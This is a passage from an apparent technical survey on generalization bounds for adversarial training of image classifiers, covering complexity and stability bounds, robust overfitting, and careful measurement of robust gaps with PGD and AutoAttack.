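where M_j limits the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer j. Under an ℓ∞ attack, √d times the largest pixel value plus ε takes the place of R + ε. With pixel values up to 1 and ε = 8/255, removing the adversary would lower this bound by only 3%.

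That weakens one of the explanations Xiao and colleagues offer. The adversarially trained VGG-19 had a gap of 58.90 points under attack but only 26.34 on clean images, which they attribute partly to a larger constant in the adversarial bound. But most of the difference between the constants is a factor of h√(log l), which comes from the method of proof. Their other explanation is that adversarially trained networks have larger weights relative to their margins. They found this pattern consistently in their experiments, but it is only a correlation. The bound can't be used to estimate how much of the gap the weights cause, because it exceeds 10⁹ for the VGG networks, and a gap in error rate cannot exceed 1.

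A better proof cannot remove the product of weight limits from a bound for the whole class. Xiao and colleagues construct a dataset and an activation function for which the complexity is at least on the order of (R + ε) · M_1 × … × M_l / √n.

One can also bound the gap by counting parameters instead of measuring weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) does this for networks with bounded weights whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Each hidden neuron therefore makes one parameter redundant, so the bound depends on S − H, the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Because the paper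 measures the distance between two networks by the largest difference between their outputs at any input, the same bound on excess risk applies without an attack and under attacks of any radius.

The bound also requires a great deal of data to be informative. One of its terms is 48√(S − H)/√n times the maximum loss, so the bound exceeds the maximum loss unless n is above 2,304 × (S − H). One of the small networks in their experiments has 2,817 parameters and S − H = 2,705, so for that network the bound is uninformative with fewer than 6.2 million examples.

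Other recent bounds use similar methods for particular models. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) uses covering numbers to bound the adversarial complexity of networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the attack enlarges the effective radius of the inputs, much as ε adds to R in the bound by Xiao and colleagues.

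### Why the bound can be far above the gap

A bound based on the model class must hold for every model in the class, including those that training would never select. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that practical networks can fit random labels. If a class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on a sample, its zero–one losses have a Rademacher complexity of 1/2. The gap is then bounded only by 1, a bound that holds for any classifier.

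Counting only the models that training can actually return can also fail to give a useful bound. Suppose the inputs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero, and training always returns a classifier that is right everywhere except at the mirror images −x_1, …, −x_n of its training inputs. A new input practically never coincides with one of those points, so the training error, test error and gap are all zero. But for any subset of a given sample, training on other data could have returned a classifier that is wrong on exactly that subset, so the complexity is again 1/2 and the bound is again 1.

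Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, prove a similar failure for certain linear classifiers and neural networks trained by gradient descent. They consider only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs, all of which have low test error. If those errors are below 1%, for example, a bound on the largest gap between training and test error, in either direction, is still above 99%.

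Such a bound is loose partly because it limits how far the training error can be from the test error in either direction. In the mirror-image example, the large deviations all occur where the training error is above the test error, which does no harm. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that class bounds might still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Xiao and colleagues used such a penalty, so the negative result need not apply to their networks. Still, a much tighter bound will probably have to account for how the algorithm responds to its data.

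### Classes that adversarial training cannot learn

The isolated errors in the mirror-image example were harmless because nobody attacked the classifier. Under attack, a single misclassified point makes the classifier fail on every example within the radius. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) use this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* to construct a class that ordinary training can learn but adversarial training cannot.

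The VC dimension measures the size of a class as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, ordinary ERM gets as close as we like to the best classifier in the class, given enough examples, and the number of examples needed does not depend on the data distribution.

The construction takes 3m inputs that are far enough apart that their perturbation regions don't overlap. The correct label is always +1. Each classifier outputs +1 everywhere except at m isolated points, which lie near m different inputs. No two classifiers share such a point, so the VC dimension of the class is at most 1. Every classifier is correct on all 3m inputs, so the ordinary gap is zero.

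Now suppose that the data come from only 2m of the inputs, chosen at random, and that the learner trains on m examples. One classifier has all its wrong points near the other m inputs, so it is perfectly robust on these data, but the learner cannot tell from the sample which classifier that is. The best it can do is pick a classifier whose wrong points all lie near inputs it has not seen. At least half of the unseen inputs are among the 2m that the data come from, so on average at least m/2 wrong points lie near those 2m inputs. The average error under attack is therefore at least (m/2)/(2m), or 25%. Adversarial training reaches a training error of zero, so the average gap is also at least 25%.

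Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every m into one class, whose VC dimension is still at most 1. For any sample size, every rule that must choose a member of this class, including adversarial training, fails on some distribution.

A learning rule can succeed if it is allowed to output a classifier outside the class. In the example, the classifier "always +1" is perfectly robust but is not in the class. More generally, Montasser and colleagues fit robust classifiers to small subsets of the sample and combine them by majority vote. This works for every class with a finite VC dimension, although the number of examples required can grow exponentially with that dimension.

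The result is a reason for caution about adversarial training in general, but it has little bearing on ordinary neural networks because it depends on classifiers whose answer flips at isolated points. The bound by Deng and colleagues implies that adversarial ERM does learn, given enough data, when the network's weights are bounded and the loss varies smoothly with the output.

### Smooth models and the law of robustness

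Limiting how fast the output can change rules out isolated errors. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies the class of all functions with outputs between −1 and 1 that change by at most L per unit of distance in the input. With squared loss, the adversary at most doubles the complexity of this class. The worst loss near an input depends only on the function's highest and lowest values near that input. As the input moves, those two values also change by at most L per unit, so each is a function in the class. The adversarial loss is therefore the larger of two ordinary losses.

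More and colleagues connect this to Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness. According to this law, a model that fits noisy data more closely than the noise level must either change steeply between examples or, under certain assumptions about the data, have far more parameters than it needs just to fit the examples. Bubeck and Sellke left the law's relation to the adversarial gap as an open problem.

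The link is a lower bound on the gap. Suppose the responses contain noise with variance σ², and a model has an ordinary training loss of T. A perturbation of size ε changes its prediction by at most Lε, so its adversarial training loss is at most (√T + Lε)². Its adversarial test loss is at least σ², because no model can predict the noise. Hence

test loss − training loss ≥ σ² − (√T + Lε)²

With σ² = 0.25, T = 0.01 and Lε = 0.1, the adversarial training loss is at most 0.04, and the difference is at least 0.21. This lower bound applies to the trained model, not just to the worst one in a class, but it becomes uninformative once Lε reaches 0.4.

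Combining this inequality with the symmetrisation bound shows that the class must be complex enough to allow such a difference, so L must be large. More and colleagues find that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same rate as without an adversary. For CIFAR-10, where n is 50,000 and d is 3072, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this rate requires almost no growth in L.

They also report that the rate depends on the radius once they restrict the class to functions with a small adversarial loss. But these functions belong to the original class, so the n^(1/d) requirement still applies to them. For a fixed radius, the new bound on L levels off as n grows, so it is weaker. The change in rate comes from the method of proof and does not show that these functions have different smoothness requirements.

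### How much data robustness can require

A different way to study the limits of robust learning is to fix the distribution and allow any algorithm. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, use the same kind of Gaussian data as Hayes, but with class means θ* and −θ*, where the coordinates of θ* may differ. The noise again has standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, and the attack is ℓ∞ with radius ε. They prove three results, where each c is an unspecified constant:

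| Task | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | ‖θ*‖₂ = √d, σ ≤ c·d^(1/4) | One example gives an error of at most 1%, with high probability |
| Robust classification, sufficient data | The same, with ε ≤ 1/4 | An adversarial error of at most 1%, with high probability, from one example if ε ≤ d^(−1/4)/4, and otherwise from n ≥ c·ε²√d |
| Robust classification, insufficient data | θ* drawn from a standard normal distribution, σ = c·d^(1/4), n ≤ c·ε²√d/log d | Every algorithm has an expected adversarial error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 |

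The error in the last row is almost one half, the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer. With so little data and a large d, a classifier that averages the examples, each multiplied by its label, still fits them under attack, so almost all of this error is gap. A better algorithm or a different model class would not help. The adversary does not need to see the model, because the proof uses a single perturbation for each class.

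For a fixed radius, robust classification therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary classification, up to a logarithmic factor. This describes growth with dimension and can't be converted into a number of images. If we take the model literally with d = 3,072, one example is enough up to a radius of 0.034, which covers an attack of 8/255, or 0.031. But the model's class means have coordinates of size about 1. If the pixel averages of two classes lay only 0.1 either side of their midpoint, the same attack would correspond to a radius of 0.31 in the model, beyond the range of the second result. Schmidt and colleagues, who measured a gap of about 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10, suggest that the dataset may be too small for robust training, but we can't tell from the theorem whether it is.

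The distribution of the data also matters. In a second model, every coordinate is −1 or +1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary classification, and linear classifiers need many more to withstand an attack. But rounding every coordinate to −1 or +1 before classifying undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is then enough for robust classification too. Images of handwritten digits are close to this model, because most of their pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding step to a network for digits, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust.

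## Bounding the gap by how the training algorithm behaves

A bound for a whole model class has to cover models that training would never select. We can avoid this by studying how much the loss on a training example changes when we replace that example and retrain. On average, this change is exactly the overfitting gap. For gradient descent on a smooth loss, this approach gives a bound that shrinks as the sample grows. An adversary makes the loss less smooth, which adds a term to the bound that does not shrink, although the gap itself can still go to zero.

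### The replace-one identity

Train a model θ̂ on z_1, …, z_n. Then swap z_i for a fresh example, retrain, and call the new model θ̂^(i). As before, g is the ordinary or adversarial loss on one example. The identity is

gap = the average over i of E[g(θ̂^(i), z_i) − g(θ̂, z_i)]

The gap is therefore the average rise in the loss on a training example when that example is removed and replaced.

The proof uses the fact that the retrained model was trained without z_i, on a sample with the same distribution as the original one, so the expectation of g(θ̂^(i), z_i) is the expected test loss. The average of g(θ̂, z_i) over all i is the training loss. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives this argument and traces it to Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) and to *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010). Unlike the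 two-sample proof, it doesn't require the trained model to minimise the training loss, so it also covers a network whose training is stopped early.

The yes-or-no example with three training examples provides a quick check. Swapping one answer can change the fitted model only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. When they disagree, the model predicts the original answer correctly before the swap. After the swap it predicts the new answer, so it gets the original wrong if the two differ, which has probability 0.32. The average rise in loss is therefore 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.102, which matches the gap found earlier.

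For a case with a formula, let the model be a single number θ and the loss (z − θ)², where z has variance σ². The fitted model is the sample mean z̄. Its expected training loss is σ²(1 − 1/n) and its expected test loss is σ²(1 + 1/n), so the gap is 2σ²/n. To get the same result from the identity, replace z_i with z_i′:

1. The mean falls by d = (z_i − z_i′)/n, where a negative d means that it rises.
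2. The loss on z_i rises by 2d(z_i − z̄) + d².
3. The first term has expectation 2σ²/n − 2σ²/n², and the second has expectation 2σ²/n².

The sum is again 2σ²/n.

### Uniform stability

To turn the identity into a bound, we need to limit how much a swap can change the loss. A training algorithm is γ-uniformly stable if, for any two samples that differ in one example, the expected losses of the two fitted models differ by at most γ on every possible z. For such an algorithm, the gap is at most γ.

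*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this definition deliberately stringent because the same bound must hold for every pair of samples and every test point. In the yes-or-no example, some samples are split so evenly that one swap reverses the fitted model, changing its loss on a "yes" from 0 to 1. So γ is 1 for every odd sample size, even though the gap goes to zero as the sample grows.

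Regularised training is much more stable. Suppose a penalty makes the training loss strongly convex, so that moving a distance r from the minimum raises that loss by at least λr²/2. Suppose also that the loss on any example changes by at most L per unit of distance in the parameters. Let r be the distance between the models fitted before and after a swap.

1. Moving from the first model to the second raises the training loss on the first sample by at least λr²/2. Moving back raises the training loss on the second sample by at least as much.
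2. When we add these two increases, the n − 1 shared examples cancel. The two swapped examples contribute at most 2Lr/n, so λr² ≤ 2Lr/n.
3. Hence r ≤ 2L/(λn), and the loss on any example changes by at most 2L²/(λn).

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a version of this with 4 in place of 2. They also construct a problem for which a bound based on the model class is useless. The model is a vector with infinitely many coordinates. Each example reveals a random half of them, and the loss is the length of the revealed part. In any finite sample, some coordinate is never revealed. A vector of length 1 along that coordinate has a training loss of 0 and a test loss of 1/2, so the largest deviation over the class is at least 1/2 however large the sample. Adding a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared length does not change that deviation, but the stability argument proves the fitted model's gap is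 of order 1/n.

### How two training runs drift apart

Neural networks train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which picks an example or a small batch at each step and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers its loss:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α · (gradient of the loss on the chosen example at θ_t)

Here α is the step size, or learning rate. Hardt and colleagues compare two runs on samples that differ in one example. Both runs have the same starting point and pick examples in the same order. At each step, one of two things happens:

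- With probability 1/n, they pick the example that differs. Each run moves by at most αL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αL.
- Otherwise they pick the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth, and the step size is small enough, the distance does not grow.

After T steps the expected distance is at most 2αLT/n, which gives

gap ≤ 2αL²T/n

"Smooth" means that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance in the parameters. The step size must also be at most 2/β. Nearby runs then have similar gradients and move almost in parallel. Without smoothness, they can move apart even when they train on the same example. For instance, the loss |θ| has gradient −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. If the runs are at −0.001 and 0.001 and the step size is 0.1, one step takes them to 0.099 and −0.099, and the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198.

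If each step uses one example, T is n times the number of epochs, so n cancels from the bound. For α = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound is 0.02 after one epoch and 4 after 200. The bound shrinks with more data only if the step size or the number of epochs also falls.

Without convexity, a shared step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + αβ, so it could grow exponentially. Hardt and colleagues control this growth with step sizes that shrink like 1/t. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until the differing example first comes up, which happens within the first t steps with probability at most t/n. The resulting bound is of order T^q/n for some q below 1. But a step size proportional to 1/t falls to a thousandth of its initial value by the thousandth step, whereas practitioners often keep it constant for a hundred epochs. *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate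 Õ(1/n²)* (2024) notes that bounds of order T/n for non-convex losses become less meaningful once T exceeds n.

### What the adversary changes

Adversarial training breaks the smoothness assumption. In the linear model from earlier sections, the ordinary loss on one coordinate, −θu, is smooth, but the adversarial loss, −θu + ε|θ|, has a kink at θ = 0. There the adversary reverses the direction of its attack, and the gradient jumps by 2ε.

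Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, show that the kinks can't be arbitrarily sharp. If the ordinary loss is smooth, then for any two settings of the parameters

difference between the adversarial gradients ≤ β · (distance between the parameters) + η, with η = 2L_z·ε

L_z limits how fast the gradient with respect to the parameters changes as the input changes. The extra η arises because the worst perturbations for two nearly identical models can lie on opposite sides of the allowed region, up to 2ε apart. In the linear model, L_z is 1, so η equals the jump of 2ε.

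Two runs can now drift apart by up to αη at every step, even when they pick the same example. For a convex loss and a step size of at most 1/β, this gives

AT gap ≤ 2LL_z·εαT + 2L²αT/n

The second term is the bound for ordinary training, and the first does not depend on n. For example, if L = L_z = 1, α = 0.01, ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000, the first term is almost 1,600 times the second and exceeds 1 after about 1,600 steps, or four epochs with batches of 128.

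Xiao and colleagues use the bound to explain robust overfitting. They add a standard bound on how far SGD is from the lowest training loss, D²/(αT) + αL², where D is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. The sum falls at first and later rises, with its minimum at

T* = D / (α·√(Lη + 2L²/n))

With the same numbers and D = 1, the upper bound reaches its minimum at T* of about 400 steps, compared with 15,800 without an adversary. This plausibly explains why adversarial training benefits from stopping early, but the test loss could keep falling after T* even though the bound rises.

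Their experiments agree with the bound in some respects. They trained a PreActResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset, with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and radii from 2/255 to 10/255. Late in training, accuracy on attacked test images fell faster at larger radii. The fall was roughly proportional to εT at small radii, as in the upper bound, and closer to ε√T at large radii, as in their lower bound. They also observed robust overfitting on ImageNet after training an already robust ResNet-50 for another 50 epochs. But a larger radius also makes the task harder, so the faster fall at larger radii is consistent with other explanations too. Testing the bound's most distinctive feature, the term without n, would require varying the amount of data.

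### Whether the extra term belongs to the gap

For a network of fixed size, the parameters after T steps are within αLT of the starting point. If T stays fixed while n grows, a generalisation bound that covers every network in that region shrinks to zero, with or without an adversary, and so does the gap. The extra term, which does not depend on n, therefore can't be the limit of the gap, though it may still matter at realistic sample sizes.

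The lower bound is consistent with this. Xiao and colleagues construct losses for which the distance between the two runs' parameters is at least of order ηα√T + αLT/n. But models with distant parameters can have almost the same loss, and the differences in loss can cancel on average. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) finds a clear difference between stability and the actual gap for gradient descent that rounds its parameters.

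For strongly convex losses, Xiao and colleagues bound the gap by Lη/λ + 2L²/(λn), where the first term again does not depend on n. But the argument for regularised training did not use smoothness, so it also applies to the adversarial loss. It shows that a model that minimises the adversarial training loss has a gap of at most 2L²/(λn) at any radius. This extra term must therefore come from SGD or from the method of proof.

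*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes it by changing the algorithm. The new algorithm adds a penalty that ties the weights to an anchor point, minimises the penalised adversarial loss, moves the anchor part of the way towards the result, and repeats. A strong enough penalty makes each penalised problem strongly convex, so swapping one training example has an effect of order 1/n. The paper's bound for convex losses then shrinks as n grows, provided the algorithm solves each penalised problem to within an error of order 1/n.

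Other analyses of plain SGD keep the extra term. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) adds αη at every update, and *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) finds a similar dependence on ε when several connected machines train together.

All these bounds rely on assumptions that are far from practice. The convex case excludes deep networks, and the non-convex case again needs step sizes that shrink like 1/t. Both require a single value of L_z that holds for all parameters and inputs, and that value could be enormous for a deep network.

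### PAC-Bayesian bounds during training

PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a distribution over models instead of a single model. Before seeing the data, we choose a distribution P over the parameters, called the prior. Training then produces another distribution Q, called the posterior, which can depend on the data in any way. The bound charges for the difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is zero if they are equal and grows as Q concentrates where P puts little probability. If the loss lies between 0 and C, then for any β > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

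average test loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/β + βC²/(8n)

(This β is unrelated to smoothness.) The inequality also holds for the adversarial loss, because it too is a bounded loss on one example. The last two terms add up to 0.22 when n = 50,000, C = 1, δ = 5%, the divergence is 5,000 and β is chosen to minimise their sum.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, track such a bound over the course of adversarial training. Their posterior Q at each step is the distribution of weights that the random choice of batches would produce. They approximate the adversarial training loss near a reference point by a quadratic function. Averaging this function over Q adds a variance term, half the sum of λ_i·s_i² over all directions i in weight space, where λ_i is the curvature of the loss in direction i and s_i² is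 the variance of the weights in that direction.

When training has settled into a steady state, they find

λ_i·s_i² = α·c_i / [(1 − κ)(2 − αλ_i/(1 + κ))]

where c_i is the variance of the gradient noise between batches and κ is the momentum, the share of the previous update that SGD carries over. The steady state requires λ_i to stay below 2(1 + κ)/α, because SGD overshoots in directions that curve more sharply. With κ = 0.9, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01.

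Xu and Zhang estimated these quantities for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using up to 20 of the most sharply curved directions. When the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100, the variance term and the test error under attack both dropped sharply. Over the next 50 epochs, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold, while the variance term and the test error slowly rose again. In ordinary training, both curvature and noise fell almost to zero once the learning rate reached 0.001.

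The timing fits robust overfitting well, but the variance term can't by itself explain why the test loss rises while the training loss falls. It is part of the average training loss under Q, so it raises the training and test sides of the bound equally and cancels from the gap. In the bound, the widening gap has to come from the divergence. The most closely tracked part of the divergence rose when the learning rate fell, then stayed roughly constant within each stage while the test error got worse.

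The steady-state formula also implies that curvature matters less than their account suggests. Sharper curvature reduces the variance of the weights almost in proportion, so the product λ_i·s_i² hardly changes unless λ_i is near its limit. Far from that limit, most of the increase would come from the noise.

The analysis assumes that Q is Gaussian, that the quadratic approximation holds, and that curvature and gradient noise share the same directions. Xu and Zhang checked the last assumption and found that the leading directions largely agree. The quadratic approximation smooths out the kinks that produce the extra term in the stability bound. Their diagnostics also omit the training loss at the reference point and a constant that depends on the number of weights, so they show how parts of the bound change over time but don't quantify the gap.

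### Exact dynamics in high dimensions

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculates the course of training instead of bounding it. The models depend on the input only through one weighted sum, as in linear and logistic regression, and the data come from two Gaussian classes. As the input dimension grows, the random path of the adversarial test loss approaches a deterministic curve that can be computed from a system of differential equations.

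Least squares shows what the adversary does. If the model's error on an example is r, an ℓ2 attack of radius ε can increase its size to |r| + ε‖θ‖₂. When r is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average squared error under attack is

s² + 2ε·√(2/π)·s·‖θ‖₂ + ε²‖θ‖₂²

The last term is an ordinary ridge penalty. The middle term also pulls the weights towards zero, but adds a push to reduce s. The balance between these effects depends on ‖θ‖₂/s, which changes during training. For data from a single class, Sabelli proves that adversarial SGD behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary SGD with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both adapt to this ratio. If the ratio converges, SGD ends at the solution of a ridge regression.

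In ordinary least squares without noise, SGD with a small enough constant learning rate moves steadily closer to the best parameters. No constant learning rate guarantees this in adversarial training, because individual examples still have nonzero gradients at the adversarial optimum and each step can push the parameters away from it.

These results describe the test loss but not the overfitting gap, because in them SGD uses each example only once. The loss on each example just before its update is therefore an unbiased estimate of the current test loss. Practical adversarial training, however, goes through the same images up to 200 times. The theory also requires the exact worst-case perturbation, which is not available for a deep network.

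### Benign overfitting under attack

A training loss near zero does not always mean a large gap. In "benign overfitting", a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still predicts well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that this can happen under attack in a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one.

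In their data, one patch contains one of two fixed signals, μ₊ or μ₋, depending on the class. The signals have equal length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles. The other patches contain only Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. The adversary can move every patch by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. Training succeeds if n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) is large enough and ε is small enough compared with ‖μ‖. The adversarial training loss then falls to any chosen target, and with high probability the test error under attack is at most

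exp(−C·(‖μ‖ − ε)²/σ²)

for some constant C. At small radii the network learns to attend to the signal. At moderate radii the attack prevents this, and the network gives all patches nearly equal weight, like a linear model. It can still succeed, but it needs a stronger signal or more data.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every classifier has an error of at least 25% once ε reaches ‖μ‖, but a smaller radius is enough to make the classes indistinguishable. The signals are √2·‖μ‖ apart, so an adversary with a radius of 0.71‖μ‖ can move both to their midpoint. Every classifier then has an error of at least 50%, so the formula above can apply only below that radius.

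In experiments on artificial data, they trained on 2 to 22 examples with 1,024 dimensions per patch, using an attack radius of 5% of the signal's length, until the loss was below 0.01. Whether accuracy under attack was high or low depended on the number of examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio, as the theorem predicts. They report the same pattern on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet pictures, after adding noise to control that ratio.

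The theorem requires d to grow at least as fast as n². For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion, while a whole image has only 3,072 values. The theorem also assumes that every image in a class contains exactly the same signal and that every label is correct. The last assumption is essential for a small gap. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, no classifier could have a test error below 10%, so a model with almost no adversarial training error would have a gap close to 10 percentage points or larger.

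## Measuring the gap on a trained network

The bounds are too loose to show how large a real network's gap is, but we can estimate it by attacking the trained network on its training images and on new ones. On CIFAR-10, a gap measured in 2018 was about 50 percentage points. Two papers from 2025 and 2026 report gaps from under 1 point to about 27 points for adversarially trained networks. These gaps are smaller mostly because the newer networks fit their training images less closely. Details of the procedure can change the result by several points.

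### Freezing the weights

Training software usually reports a running loss, which averages the loss on every batch of an epoch just before the network learns from that batch, so most of these losses are computed with older weights. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.20 during the last epoch. The running loss is then 0.25, although the finished network has a training loss of 0.20. If the test loss is 0.50, using the running loss gives a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.30. The first step is to stop training and compute both losses with the final weights.

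The network must also run in the same mode on both sets. During training, dropout switches off random neurons, and batch normalisation rescales signals using the current batch instead of stored averages. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) both use weight averaging, which causes a further mismatch. The finished network's weights are a running average over many updates, so a loss computed during training with the unaveraged weights is the loss of a different network.

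### Matching the loss, the attack and the images

Many methods minimise something other than the adversarial loss. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, minimises the clean cross-entropy plus a multiple of the difference between the network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. Bartoldson's group combines TRADES with label smoothing of 0.1, which usually means taking a tenth of the target probability from the right label and spreading it evenly over all ten classes. With such targets, even a perfect network has a cross-entropy of 0.50. Subtracting a training loss computed with these targets from a plain cross-entropy on test images would make the gap look far too small. Whatever the training objective, we should compute the same loss, with the original labels, on the training and test sets.

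The training and test losses must also use the same attack, with the same number of steps, step size and random restarts. The ImageNet models in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, for example, train against two steps of PGD. Comparing their training loss with a test loss under ten steps would mix the overfitting gap with the difference between the attacks. Perturbations saved during training are also unsuitable, because they were computed for older weights.

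The radius is easy to get wrong because many programs subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation before an image reaches the network. On CIFAR-10 that standard deviation is about a quarter of full brightness, so a limit of 8/255 on the rescaled values allows a change of only about 2/255 in the original image. Published radii can also be wrong. For one ImageNet experiment with an ℓ2 attack, Rice and colleagues give a radius of 76/255 in their tables, 128/255 in the text and 3 in the appendix. The figure in the tables is probably 765/255, which equals 3, with the last digit missing, since the attack moves 0.5 per step and 0.5 is already more than 76/255.

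Finally, we preprocess the training and test images in the same way. We switch off the random cropping and flipping used in training, because they would raise the measured training loss and make the gap too small.

### Reporting both cross-entropy and error rate

Cross-entropy and the error rate can move in opposite directions. Take a yes-or-no classifier that is wrong on 50% of attacked test images. It gives the right label a probability of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, so its cross-entropy is 0.71. After more training it is wrong on only 48%, but it is much more confident. Those probabilities are now 0.99 and 0.01, so its cross-entropy is 2.22. Judged by its error rate alone, the network has improved slightly, but its loss has tripled.

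A gap in loss can also be missing from the error rate when that rate is close to 100% on both sets. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without an adversary and report a gap in error rate of 0.0, because twenty steps of PGD make the network misclassify every test image and almost every training image. Its cross-entropy could still differ considerably between the two sets.

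### Keeping a test set out of every decision

Saving the network after every epoch and keeping the version with the lowest test error repeats the selection bias that made the training loss too low. The bias is smaller here because there are fewer candidates and they resemble one another. Suppose a hundred checkpoints are equally good, each measured test error has a standard error of 0.5 points, and any two measurements have a correlation of 0.95. The lowest measurement will be about 0.28 points below the true test error on average.

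A separate validation set avoids choosing the checkpoint on the test set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose when to stop training a PreActResNet-18. The chosen checkpoint had an error of 46.9% on attacked test images, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. In this case, 1,000 images were enough to find a stopping point almost as good as the best one. But the checkpoint was chosen for its low validation error, so that error tends to underestimate the error on new images. The gap should therefore be measured with a third set of images that played no part in choosing the checkpoint, the learning rate or the method.

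### Working out the sampling error

With 10,000 test images and an error rate of 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

A 95% interval therefore extends about one point either way. With 1,000 images, a common choice for slow attacks, the standard error is 1.6 points. The training side has no sampling error if we attack all the training images, because the training loss is by definition the average over those images. If we attack a random 10,000 of them and find an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 0.4 points for the training figure and about 0.64 points for the gap. For cross-entropy, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √n, and a few confident mistakes can make it large.

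Training the same network several times does not measure the sampling error from the test set, because every run is tested on the same images. *Better Diffusion Models* reports five runs of one configuration, with an accuracy under attack of 63.35% and a spread of 0.12 points, while the sampling error is about 0.48 points. The five runs also share their training images, but the gap is defined as an average over training samples. To estimate that average, we would have to train on several different samples.

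### Repeating the measurement with a stronger attack

The usual stronger attack is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and requires no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and needs only the network's outputs, so it still works if the gradients are uninformative. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, ranks its entries by AutoAttack and is also open to attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack may have been too weak.

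*PRBench* reports the following test accuracies (in per cent) and gaps (in percentage points) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The CVaR method trains on the highest losses among randomly chosen perturbations.

| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Gap under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 41.8 | 33.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| PGD adversarial training | 50.9 | 49.5 | 46.3 | 25.0 |
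| TRADES | 54.1 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 16.1 |

Under 20-step PGD, the CVaR network seems moderately robust and has a gap of just 1.1 points. But AutoAttack makes it misclassify every test image, so that gap only describes the network's performance against an attack too weak to be a useful test of robustness.

For the adversarially trained network, AutoAttack lowers test accuracy by another 3.1 points. To see how this changes the gap, we have to run AutoAttack on training images too. If accuracy falls equally on both sets, PGD was somewhat weak but measured the gap correctly. If it falls more on test images, PGD underestimated the gap. Few papers do this because AutoAttack is slow, but a random subset of the training images would be enough.

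AutoAttack is suitable for measuring error rates but not cross-entropy, because it stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it and doesn't search for the highest loss. PGD with more steps and more random restarts is better for measuring cross-entropy.

For some networks, it is possible to prove for individual images that no perturbation within the radius causes a misclassification. The share of images without such a proof is an upper limit on the adversarial error, and the error under PGD is a lower limit. If the adversarial error is between 0.20 and 0.30 on training images and between 0.50 and 0.58 on test images, the gap is at least 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and at most 0.58 − 0.20 = 0.38.

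### Catastrophic overfitting

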